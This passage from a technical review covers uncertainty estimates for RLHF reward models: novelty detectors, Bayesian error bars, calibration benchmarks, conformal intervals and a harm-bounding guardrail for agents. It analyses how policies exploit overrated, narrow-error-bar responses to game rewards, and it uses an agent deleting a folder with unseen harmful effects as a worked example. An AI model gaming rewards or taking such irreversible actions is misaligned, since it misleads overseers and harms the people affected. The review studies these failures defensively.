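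On the other two benchmarks, the detector did better without the reward model, and the best setting on GSM8K gave novelty four times the weight of the reward. The detector was therefore hardly correcting a useful score. This reward model may have been poor at mathematics. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an OpenAssistant reward model of the same type on GSM8K. It scored a correct answer above an incorrect one of similar length in 49.5% of cases, no better than chance. When they made the correct answer much longer, the figure rose to 83.7%. Yu and colleagues also saw overoptimization with two newer reward models, but they show the detector's benefit only for the OpenAssistant one.

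Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. The prompt required the policy to put its final number after four hash signs. Yu and colleagues print three wrong responses that the reward model rated highly and three correct ones that the detector favored. In one problem, a debt of $100 grows by 2% a month for three months. The wrong response treats the rate as annual and arrives at $105, while the correct one gives $106. All three wrong responses also lack the line with the hash signs, which all three correct ones have, so the detector may have reacted to the missing line rather than the mistake. The researchers note that on easier problems, selecting by novelty alone at least filters out badly formatted responses. Formatting or cut-off answers may also explain the reward model's 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, where guessing would do better because many questions offer only a few options.

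With a random target, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's features in the same series of tests. A more powerful predictor roughly halved the training error, from 0.242 to 0.127, but accuracy at n = 512 fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. Yu and colleagues think that the stronger predictor also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses, which left less error to detect. The novelty score therefore has no fixed conversion into reward points, and developers have to tune both the predictor and k.

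### When prediction error equals posterior variance

In a linear model, the connection with a posterior is simple. Suppose the target and the predictor each multiply a response's two features by random weights with a variance of 1, and the second feature is zero in all the training responses. Training then makes the predictor's first weight match the target's but leaves its second weight at the random starting value.

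For a new response with features (1, 0), the error is zero. For one with features (0, 1), the error is the difference between two independent random weights, and the average square of that difference is 2. Half of this is 1, the same variance that the linear-head posterior gave this response. In general, half the average squared error equals the squared length of the part of the feature vector in directions absent from the training data. A Bayesian linear regression with the same prior and noise-free labels has exactly this variance.

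The match is possible because the variance in such a regression depends on which inputs have labels, not on the values of those labels. The match fails when the labels are noisy. In the earlier example, the 400 near-even comparisons left a standard deviation of 0.10 on the first feature, but the prediction error there is zero.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend the result to infinitely wide neural networks in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. They prove that half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble whose members start from different random weights. If the target and predictor each have K outputs, half the mean squared error has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 ensemble members, so a detector with four outputs is as informative as an ensemble of five networks. They have to construct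 a special target to match a true Bayesian posterior.

These equivalences hold only when the target is random and has the same architecture as the predictor. Yu and colleagues use a trained target and a different, lighter predictor, so their novelty score may not equal any ensemble's variance. They did not compare the score with an ensemble or a Laplace approximation.

Their own theorem also assumes a random target. It represents each response as a vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and divides the directions in which responses vary into tested and untested ones. The true reward is linear and depends only on the tested directions. The learned reward is correct there but adds a spurious linear term in the untested ones. If s is the standard deviation of the spurious term divided by that of the true reward, ordinary best-of-n obtains this share of the best true reward among the n responses:

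1 / √(1 + s²)

For s = 1, ordinary best-of-n obtains 71% of the best available reward, whatever n is. Under caution, the expected shortfall from the best available reward stays bounded as n grows. Since that best reward grows roughly as √(2 log n), the share obtained under caution approaches 100%, and the lead over ordinary best-of-n grows in proportion to √(log n).

How large n must be before the theorem guarantees that caution does better than ordinary best-of-n depends on the number of untested directions. If there is one untested direction, s = 1 and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the limit on the shortfall with caution is 0.80. Ordinary best-of-n falls short by that much at about n = 200, so the guarantee holds only for larger n. With 100 untested directions and the same s, the limit is ten times higher and no practical n is large enough for the guarantee, though caution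 might still do better in practice.

The theorem's most important assumption is that untested directions never affect the true reward. Whatever makes a response unfamiliar can then cause it to be overrated but can't make it better, so the theorem leaves out the main drawback of pessimism. The spurious term also behaves like independent noise, so the model doesn't reproduce the fall in accuracy that motivated the method.

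### Where novelty and reward uncertainty part

A novelty detector with a random target weights every unfamiliar feature equally, whereas a reward posterior can weight each feature by how much it might change the reward. Suppose the training responses to medical questions contain no drug doses and no British spelling. A sensible prior might give the reward weight for doses a variance of 1 and the reward weight for spelling a variance of 0.01. The reward then has a standard deviation of 1 for an answer that differs from the training responses by one unit of the dose feature, and 0.1 for an answer that differs by one unit of the spelling feature. The detector gives both answers the same novelty score on average.

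Ratings can also show that a difference is harmless. In one of the printed GSM8K problems, three cages hold 10 hamsters each and three hold 5 guinea pigs each, and the task is to find the total number of rodents. A policy that normally explains its steps in prose might use a small table instead and reach the correct total of 45. If people have compared many tables with prose and shown no preference, the reward posterior for the table will be narrow, but a detector trained only on the policy's prose would still penalise the table.

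Now suppose a response explains the same steps in the usual prose, adds 30 and 15 to get 55, and puts 55 after the hash signs. It resembles thousands of training responses, so its novelty score will probably be low, but low novelty is not evidence that an answer is right. Error bars could also miss the mistake if the reward model's features barely change when a sum is wrong. A reward model that scores wrong sums lower would help.

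Another difference is that Yu and colleagues trained the detector on the policy's own responses, as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, without removing wrong answers. A mistake that the policy makes often therefore counts as familiar, even if nobody has rated a response that contains it. If developers retrained the detector on responses from a policy that had begun to write the loop about compliance and integrity, the loop would count as familiar too. Training the detector on the responses that people rated would avoid this.

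Using the reward model's features as the target brings novelty closer to reward uncertainty. If those features change with the dose but hardly with the spelling, unfamiliar spelling should cause little error. Yu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the poor results with random targets. But reward models also respond to irrelevant style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical 4,800 responses were of each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. The scores from all five reward models they tested correlated with this measure. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. A detector built on such features could still penalise a good answer because its style resembles that of a particular language model.

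### Uncertainty expressed in the response

The uncertainty a response expresses, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 45", is different from uncertainty about its reward. If raters have consistently marked down such phrases, the reward model will give them a low score with a narrow error bar. A confident answer in a format nobody has rated should have a wide error bar. Pessimism lowers the confident answer's score but doesn't correct the unfair penalty on the hedged one.

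Fein and colleagues found this penalty in all five reward models. Adding a hedge to the correct answer made the models prefer it to a direct wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. An ideal reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

Their correction uses a linear probe, a direction in the reward model's last layer of features. They average the features of hedged answers, subtract the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scale the result to a length of 1. If p is this direction and h the features of a new response, the corrected features are

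h − (p · h) p

For example, suppose the reward model deducts 1.5 points per unit along p, and a hedged answer lies two units further along p than the direct version. The correction then removes a three-point penalty without requiring error bars or retraining.

The correction reduced the average loss from hedging to about zero. It also revealed some information about the reward models' reliability that the fixed penalty on hedging had hidden. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one of the strongest models had almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer, whether or not it could pick out that answer from the alternatives. After the correction, it preferred the direct version on 65.4% of the questions it got right and 33.7% of those it got wrong.

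A related correction shows that the probe can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. For one model, removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation between the preferred label and the model's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the same removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, though removing the directions at half strength did no harm.

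To test the hedging probe out of distribution, the researchers applied it to RewardBench2, a broad benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. The probe changed which response was preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response in these cases expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, without being told which one the probe favored. The originally preferred responses averaged 2.40 and the newly preferred ones 3.29, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.000009).

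This confirms that the probe affects hedging beyond the phrase used to build it, but the ratings did not measure correctness. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 hardly changed, so the new preferences must have been wrong about as often as the old ones. Adding a novelty penalty could also undo part of the probe's effect, because a detector trained on responses that seldom contain hedges may treat an honest "I'm not entirely sure" as unfamiliar and lower that response's score again.

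## How accurate and how costly the error bars are

Researchers can test error bars on rewards against people's choices, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores with error bars into a range for the probability that people will prefer one response to the other. A novelty score only ranks responses by how unusual they are, so it makes no prediction about ratings to test. *RewardUQ*, published by a group at ETH Zurich in February 2026, tested four common methods of producing error bars in this way. Most earlier studies had used a single method and looked only at whether it helped in a particular application.

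### Measuring whether error bars are right

Each method gives a response a mean score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − cu to r + cu, where c is a scaling factor. Suppose response A's interval is 1 to 3 and response B's is 0 to 2. The means differ by one point, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. The upper bound on this probability uses A's highest score and B's lowest, giving σ(3 − 0), or 95%. The lower bound uses A's lowest score and B's highest, giving σ(1 − 2), or 27%.

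The ETH researchers call a prediction confident when the two intervals do not overlap, which means that even the lower bound for the favoured response is above 50%. A good method is often confident when it is right and seldom confident when it is wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, and both rates are shares of all comparisons, their ranking score is

(confident and right) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

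Here are the scores of three invented models on 1,000 comparisons:

| Model | Confident, right | Unsure, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, useful error bars | 500 | 300 | 50 | 150 | 0.46 |
| 80% accurate, no error bars | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% accurate, no error bars | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.62 |

When two models are equally accurate, the one with useful error bars scores higher. But the most accurate model has the highest score even though it has no error bars, so a high score may come from better predictions alone.

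The researchers also measure calibration separately for predictions and for bounds. For predictions they use the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. For bounds they count an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bound. If the lower bound averages 55% in a group of comparisons, the error is 5 percentage points when the favoured response wins 50% of them and zero when it wins 90%. Upper bounds need no separate check, because an upper bound on A beating B gives a lower bound on B beating A. Extremely wide error bars would never be violated, so this measure is informative only alongside the rate of confident, correct predictions.

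These bounds can also be wider than necessary. Zhu and colleagues' analysis of coverage showed that uncertainty shared by two responses does not affect the choice between them. But it can still make their intervals overlap, in which case the prediction is counted as uncertain.

### Four methods on the same tests

The ETH researchers compared four ways to estimate uncertainty: 20 small networks, or heads, on one frozen language model; eight sets of LoRA corrections; a Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation; and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of a network's features, repeats this 20 times, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. They applied dropout to a policy trained with DPO, whose probabilities relative to the reference policy imply a reward.

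The researchers started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons to score responses. The researchers trained each method on three datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench. They chose the settings on the smallest dataset, UltraFeedback, by excluding poorly calibrated versions and then taking the one that scored highest on ranking.

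The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the 20 heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods with frozen features did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adjust the network itself, when all of them started from a general language model. The frozen-feature methods improved considerably when they started from a Skywork reward model, whose features already suited the task. The researchers conclude that most earlier studies could have got better results, because they started from general models.

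Part of this gain must come from the 26 million earlier comparisons, about 95 times as many as in the largest of the three datasets. The Bayesian head treats the features from those comparisons as certain, so its error bars include no uncertainty about what the Skywork models had already learned.

The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Accuracy rose or levelled off with size, but the rate of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the rate of confident, correct predictions rose. The calibration charts, which compare models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, complicate this explanation because the smaller model was slightly overconfident in the few firm predictions it made.

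The calibration error was typically below 0.10 for predictions and below 0.04 for bounds. An error of 0.10 could mean that responses with a predicted 75% chance of winning actually win 65% of the time. The project's summary page gives these limits for every configuration, but the paper describes a sharp rise in the bound error for the 20 heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

The Bayesian head's error bars also differ from the Laplace approximation described earlier because the researchers dropped the factor p(1 − p) to reduce the computation needed for updates. That factor gives close comparisons more weight than one-sided ones. In the example with 400 near-even comparisons, dropping it would halve the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05. The researchers also used c = 0.5 for the Bayesian head but c = 2 for the 20 heads and for dropout. For a Gaussian, half a standard deviation on either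 side of the mean covers 38% of the probability, and two cover 95%. The Bayesian head's place in the ranking may partly reflect this choice of scale.

### Are confident scores more accurate?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used a more direct test. They trained models to predict numerical ratings, then measured the error on the half of the test responses that each method was most certain about. If the error bars are useful, this half should have smaller errors than a random half. The table gives the mean squared error.

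| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error bars, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

All 13 methods with error bars had a lower squared error than the random half on every dataset, but two rival methods had a higher average absolute error than the random half on PKU-SafeRLHF. The methods also made different predictions, so the table reflects the quality of both the scores and the error bars.

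Neither study used its error bars in reinforcement learning. The ETH researchers left it out to separate the quality of the error bars from the many other things affecting reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract to reduce reward hacking, but their experiments test only the prediction of ratings, and they leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

Good average results on a benchmark are weak evidence that the error bars are accurate on the responses an optimizer will find. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one ordinary response in 1,000 and gives it a narrow error bar. Each comparison involves two responses, so this fault can raise the average calibration error by at most about 0.002. But a sample of 1,000 responses contains at least one such response 63% of the time, and best-of-n sampling will tend to pick it because it has a high score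 and a narrow error bar. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to selective inference, in which statisticians use data to choose what to study and then must allow for that choice in their conclusions.

### What the error bars cost

The fastest methods add almost no computation to a reward model. Hahami and colleagues note that a Bayesian last layer needs one pass through the network and one matrix-vector product. With 4,096 features, the product takes about 17 million multiplications per response, while a network with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion for every token it processes.

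The table estimates the resources needed for a reward model of that size that stores each parameter in two bytes. The numbers of heads, adapters and dropout samples come from *RewardUQ*.

| Method | What training adjusts | Work per response | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer | One pass and a small matrix product | Under 0.1 GB |
| 20 small heads | About 11 million weights | One pass and 20 small heads | Under 0.1 GB |
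| Laplace approximation over LoRA weights | One set of LoRA weights | One forward and one backward pass | Depends on how it stores the matrix H |
| Eight LoRA adapters | Eight sets of LoRA weights | Eight passes | Eight small sets of weights |
| Dropout on a DPO policy | The whole policy | One pass through the policy, one through the reference policy, and 20 through the output layer | 16 GB for the reference policy |
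| Five separate reward models | Five networks | Five passes | 64 GB |

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 20 passes through the output layer take about 4 billion multiplications per token, half as many as a full pass through the network. The ETH researchers limited LoRA and dropout to models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required, although they had four GPUs with 378 GB of memory in total. Using ensemble members from different pretraining runs, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, would take far more computation than any method in the table.

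Pan and colleagues call the overhead of ensembles prohibitive for large models. How much this overhead matters depends on the rest of the training computation. For networks of equal size, a training step might need roughly one unit of work to write a response, three to update the policy, and one each for the reference policy and the reward model. Replacing the single reward model with five would raise the total from six units to ten, a substantial increase of two thirds but much less than a fivefold one. Memory could be a tighter limit than computation.

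An ensemble's variance estimate becomes more precise only slowly as members are added. For K independent members with Gaussian scores, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)). The error is 53% with eight members and 32% with 20, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. A Bayesian linear head avoids this sampling error because it computes its variance from a formula, but the result still depends on the network's features.

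Cost alone therefore does not prevent developers from trying the simpler methods. The *RewardUQ* software returns a score, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response, and is offered for production systems as well as research. This makes error bars easier to adopt but is not evidence that any developer uses them in a deployed product.

### Error bars that go out of date

An error bar that was accurate at the start of training can become too narrow as the policy changes. Pan and colleagues' method makes it easy to see why, because it comes with an explicit guarantee. Their reward model predicts a series of quantiles, values that divide the likely ratings of a response into slices of equal probability. They then adjust the intervals with a procedure called conformal prediction:

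1. They take responses with known ratings that they kept out of training.
2. For each response, they find how many neighbouring slices it takes to include the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of a given number of slices.
3. They choose the number of slices that includes the rating for about 90% of these responses.
4. For a new response, the interval is the narrowest block with that number of slices.

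If new responses and their ratings come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the interval will include the rating at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the reward model is poor, but the intervals will then be wide.

Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of responses. Suppose the intervals include the rating for 95% of ordinary answers but only 45% of answers made up of long lists. If lists make up 10% of the held-out responses, overall coverage is 90%, the intended level. If training raises the share of lists to 80%, coverage falls to 55%, although the reward model and its intervals have not changed. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make their method less reliable and propose recalibrating during training, which would require new ratings.

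They also prove a stronger result, in which the intervals become approximately right for individual responses, not just on average. It assumes that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones as data accumulate, and allows exceptions whose total probability shrinks towards zero. That probability is again measured under the original distribution, and a policy can learn to write the responses that were rare exceptions there.

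More ratings of the original policy's responses may not make the reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model generally can't represent the true reward exactly. The best approximation to the true reward on the original policy's responses then differs from the best one on the current policy's responses, however many labels there are.

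For example, suppose an answer's true quality is 6L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. Answers of 100, 200, 400 and 500 words are then worth 5, 8, 8 and 5 points. The reward model can only add a fixed number of points per hundred words. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, 99% are between answers of 100 and 200 words and 1% are between answers of 400 and 500 words. The best fit is about 2.8 points per hundred words, with a Laplace standard deviation of 0.04. The posterior therefore puts almost all its probability on a 500-word answer being about 2.8 points better than a 400-word one, when it is actually three points worse. A million comparisons in the same proportions would reduce the standard deviation to 0.004 without correcting this error.

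Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model by giving more weight to comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. They weight each comparison by the probability that the current policy would produce both of its responses, divided by the probability that the original policy would. If 90% of the current policy's pairs were between the longer answers, those comparisons would each get a weight of 90 and the others a weight of 0.1. The best fit would become −1.8 points per hundred words, which has the right sign for the long answers. But the estimate would be less precise, because 10,000 comparisons with such unequal weights carry about as much information as 123 with equal weights, so an accurate error bar would have to be wider.

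The exact correction would require retraining the reward model after every policy update, which takes too much compute. Ackermann and colleagues retrained it after every 100,000 training samples and heavily flattened the comparisons' weights to keep them stable. With their settings, a comparison that is a million times less likely under the current policy still gets a weight of about 0.99.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model to judge the results. Averaged over three runs, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with the method. Much of the gain probably came from also moving the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy after each stage. In a separate set of single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the corrected reward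 model gave 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. The experiments concern scores, not error bars, but they suggest that old comparisons can replace only some of the fresh ones needed as the policy changes.

### When training exploits the error bars

When training subtracts an error bar from the reward, it favours responses whose error bars are too small as well as those whose scores are too high. Suppose a bad response is overrated by five points and the system deducts two standard deviations. If the system correctly estimates the standard deviation as 3, it deducts six points, which more than cancels the overrating. If it estimates the standard deviation as 1, it deducts only two points, and the response is still overrated by three.

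If one response in 10,000 has this combination of faults, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including at least one. For a sample of 12,500, the number Yang and colleagues used for each prompt, the chance is 71%. A training run with 300,000 samples would include about 30 on average, and reinforcement learning would make similar responses more likely each time. A penalty that works in best-of-n sampling with small n could therefore fail after long training.

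The two faults are also likely to occur together when the score and the error bar are computed from the same features, because a response that takes on the features of good, familiar answers gets both a high score and a narrow error bar.

A small rise in an ensemble's variance during training is hard to interpret. In Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble's scores rose by only about 20% under a variance penalty. The policy may have avoided uncertain responses, or it may have found responses on which the members agreed but were wrong. The gold score supports the first explanation, but a developer without a gold model could not tell from the variance alone.

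One possible check is to use a separate set of error bars only for monitoring, not in the training objective. If these widen while the ones used in the penalty stay narrow, the policy is probably exploiting the penalty. The separate set should come from a different pretraining run, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that models from the same run share errors. Using this check to choose among many versions of a policy would gradually make the check another optimization target.

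The training rule also has to use a wide, accurate error bar correctly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each according to its advantage, (r − μ)/s, where r is the response's score and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A helpful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The mean is 9, so the helpful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66. Training would push the policy towards the long answer.

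Their remedy treats the error bars as measurement noise. If Nᵢ is the noise variance for response i, and S is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance, the new advantage is

S/(S + Nᵢ) · (rᵢ − μ)/√S

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. The helpful answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, so training would discourage it slightly more than before. It stays negative because the formula still uses the ordinary mean, which the long answer has pulled up to 9. Weighting each score by the inverse of its noise variance would lower the mean to about 5.4 and give the helpful answer a positive advantage.

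### Confident mistakes from consistent ratings

All these methods measure how firmly a training procedure settles on an answer, not whether the procedure measures what people want. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) described ten independently trained reward models of the same design that disagreed considerably about a harmless answer concerning Superman. Gopalan suggested several possible reasons, including the small number of comparisons, randomness in training, and doubt about whether people's preferences fit the model that reward modeling assumes. An ensemble's disagreement can reveal the effects of scarce data and random training, but it is a poor guide to whether the preference model is right, because all ten reward models assume the same one.

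Consistent errors by raters are harder to detect than random ones. Suppose raters who lack the time to check facts prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the wrong answer a lead of 0.85 points. More of these labels shrink the error bar without correcting the mistake, and the Laplace standard deviation of the lead falls from 0.21 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000.

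Calibration tests would not reveal the problem if the test labels came from raters with the same habit. The model predicts that these raters will choose the wrong answer 70% of the time, and they do, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its error bars correctly describe the raters' choices but give no information about which answer is true.

Labels that record how strongly a rater prefers an answer could improve calibration, which is a different problem. Hahami and colleagues suggest scoring the model's predictions against such labels with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and stated probabilities. They note that an AI rater can easily provide its confidence. But if a rater is confidently wrong, the model would learn both the mistake and the confidence.

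The most direct remedy is to get better judgments from raters. Hiring experts, allowing more time for each comparison and providing tools for checking facts can all change which answer wins. The expense could be manageable if experts judged only a small share of the comparisons and the posterior allowed for possible bias in ordinary raters.

For example, one hypothesis might be that ordinary raters judge quality correctly, so the confident answer is better by 0.85 points. A second might be that the raters are responding to the confident tone, and the answer is worse by two points. Both hypotheses predict the same ordinary ratings, so those ratings cannot change their relative weights. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the answer's lead has a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 0.85 and 0.02 under the first hypothesis alone. The wider error bar reflects uncertainty that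 more ordinary ratings would not remove.

A few expert judgements could distinguish between the two hypotheses. If experts judge by true quality, they reject the confident answer 30% of the time under the first hypothesis and 88% of the time under the second. Three rejections in a row would raise the weight of the second hypothesis from 20% to 86%, and the answer's mean lead would fall to about −1.6.

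This works only for errors that someone has thought to include. If the raters' error were instead a preference for long answers, neither hypothesis would describe it, and the error bar could again be narrow around the wrong value. More general hypotheses, such as an unknown bias for every feature of a response, would cover more of these errors, but they would leave the posterior wide almost everywhere until experts had supplied many labels. Until then, a pessimistic system would reject many good answers.

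## Agents that act in the world: uncertainty about effects

Expert raters can correct a mistaken judgement about an answer, but they can't rate consequences they never see. Suppose an agent deletes an old folder and reports, "I removed 40 GB of unused files." People have rated many such reports highly, so the posterior over its reward is narrow, with a high mean. If a colleague's monthly billing job reads the folder, the job will fail two weeks later, and the ratings of the report won't reflect the failure.

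The value of an action depends on what it causes as well as on how much people like each result:

value(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′)

Here s is the current situation, and the sum runs over every situation s′ that action a might lead to. The transition probabilities P describe the action's effects, and the reward r describes preferences. A chat model needs a posterior only over r, because the effect of each token is just to extend the text. An agent that changes files, accounts or machines also needs a posterior over P.

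### Would the user mind, and are the files in use?

Before deleting the folder, the agent gives a 20% probability that the user wants to keep the files even if nothing uses them, and a 10% probability that some program still needs them. Deleting unused files is worth 1 point if the user doesn't mind and −2 if she does. Deleting files that a program needs costs 50 points either way, and leaving them alone is worth 0. The expected value of deletion is

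0.9 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) − 0.1 × 50 = −4.64

More preference labels might show that the user doesn't mind losing unused files. This would raise the value only to −4.10, because the labels contain no information about which programs read this folder.

A read-only check does provide such information. The agent can list the programs that have the files open, search scheduled jobs for the folder's name and look up when anything last read the files. Suppose this finds 95% of uses and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the files are in use falls to

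0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.55%

Asking the user can reduce both doubts, but she knows more about her own wishes than about her colleagues' programs. The table assumes that she would know of 60% of uses, and that she answers that she doesn't mind and knows of no uses.

| Evidence | User would mind | Files in use | Value of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | −4.64 |
| Favourable preference labels | about 0% | 10% | −4.10 |
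| Clean read-only check | 20% | 0.55% | 0.12 |
| Favourable answer from the user | about 0% | 4.3% | −1.17 |
| Clean check and favourable answer | about 0% | 0.22% | 0.89 |

The last row assumes that the check's chance of missing a use doesn't depend on whether the user misses it. But both might miss a job that runs once a year, since it leaves no recent trace on the disk and nobody remembers it.

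A single error bar on the value of deletion would show that deletion was risky, but not whether the agent should inspect the disk or ask the user.

### Separate posteriors over rewards and transitions

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), a method that keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate. The environments have a finite number of states and actions, and each episode lasts a fixed number of steps. A rater compares two trajectories, each the full record of states and actions from one episode.

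The reward posterior starts as a Gaussian over the weights of known features. The transition posterior starts as a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, and is updated by counting outcomes. Suppose a deletion can leave a system working, slow or broken, and each outcome starts with a count of one. After seven deletions that leave it working and one that slows it, the estimated probabilities are 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. Every trajectory updates these counts, whether or not the rater preferred it, while the rater's choices update the reward posterior.

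The algorithm works as follows:

1. Update both priors with an existing set of compared trajectories.
2. Draw two hypotheses, each with its own reward weights and transition probabilities.
3. Compute the best policy under each hypothesis.
4. Run each policy for one episode and ask the rater which trajectory was better.
5. Update both posteriors and return to step 2.
6. After K episodes, output the best policy for the most probable rewards and transitions.

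This is Thompson sampling over whole policies. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already sampled policies this way. PSPL adds a model of the rater's competence and is designed to find the best final policy, regardless of performance during learning.

Its guarantee is that, with high probability, the gap in expected total reward between the best policy and the final one is at most of the order of √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions, H steps and K comparisons. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this expression falls to 1, out of a maximum total reward of 20, after about 3.2 million comparisons.

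Earlier data should lower the bound further, but the published formula for this effect is doubtful. It uses a limit on the rater's error rate that shrinks when the rater knows less about the true reward, apparently because of a sign error in the proof.

The guarantee doesn't account for harm the agent does while learning. Agnihotri and colleagues' analysis shows that over an endless run the algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often, so an agent that learned this way would eventually delete the folder to learn the effect. Each episode also starts afresh, but a real disk doesn't restore deleted files between episodes.

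The experiments used an approximation instead of the exact posteriors. Each draw from the posterior was approximated by refitting the model to a random subset of the comparisons with a randomly shifted prior. PSPL was tested in RiverSwim, where an agent swims against a current along a chain of states, and MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 1,000 earlier comparisons, PSPL had lower regret than two rival methods, including the one from 2019. Its regret was still lower when the level of competence assumed for the rater was wrong.

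They also applied PSPL to image generation, using a dataset of more than 500,000 human preferences. A trajectory consisted of 50 steps that gradually turned noise into an image. The rule for each step was known, so the transition posterior covered only the size of the noise, sorted into ten bins. PSPL's images scored higher on automatic quality measures than the 2019 method's, but the task had no unknown effects comparable to breaking a billing job.

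*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents Sim-OPRL, an algorithm that avoids real trials by asking for preferences between trajectories simulated in a learned model of the environment. It is pessimistic about out-of-distribution simulations and optimistic when it looks for informative comparisons. This protects real files during learning, but if the billing job never appeared in the data, the simulation probably won't show that deleting a file breaks it.

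### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

A guardrail can check each action before the agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bases such a guardrail on a posterior over theories of the world. Each theory predicts observations and gives the probability that an action will cause harm.

They compare the theories to a committee whose members all explain the available data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member's warning, but the committee's highest risk estimate is at least as high as the correct one.

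Theories are not all equally plausible, so the guardrail first drops the least plausible ones, by the same rule as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator. The parameter α again sets how much posterior weight a theory needs to stay. The bound is then

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | τ) among the plausible theories τ

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, this holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. The guardrail blocks an action when the right-hand side exceeds a threshold C.

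In the file example, suppose that only breaking a program counts as harm and C is 1%. After a clean check, the average risk over the posterior is 0.55%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows deletion. A cautious guardrail puts the risk at 100% while the theory that the files are in use remains plausible. A 95% guarantee that holds even if that theory is true requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Suppose α is just below this limit. The theory's weight is 0.0055, so it stays in the set and the cautious guardrail refuses deletion. If the user says that she knows of no use for the files, the weight falls to 0.0022, the theory leaves the set, and the cautious guardrail allows deletion.

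The guarantee assumes that the true theory has a positive prior weight and that the system can compute the posterior. The system also needs information about what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. For independent observations, they prove another version that uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted risk. This version holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

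They also show that the posterior may never settle if none of the hypotheses is true. For example, if a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 70% or 30% of the time, the posterior swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

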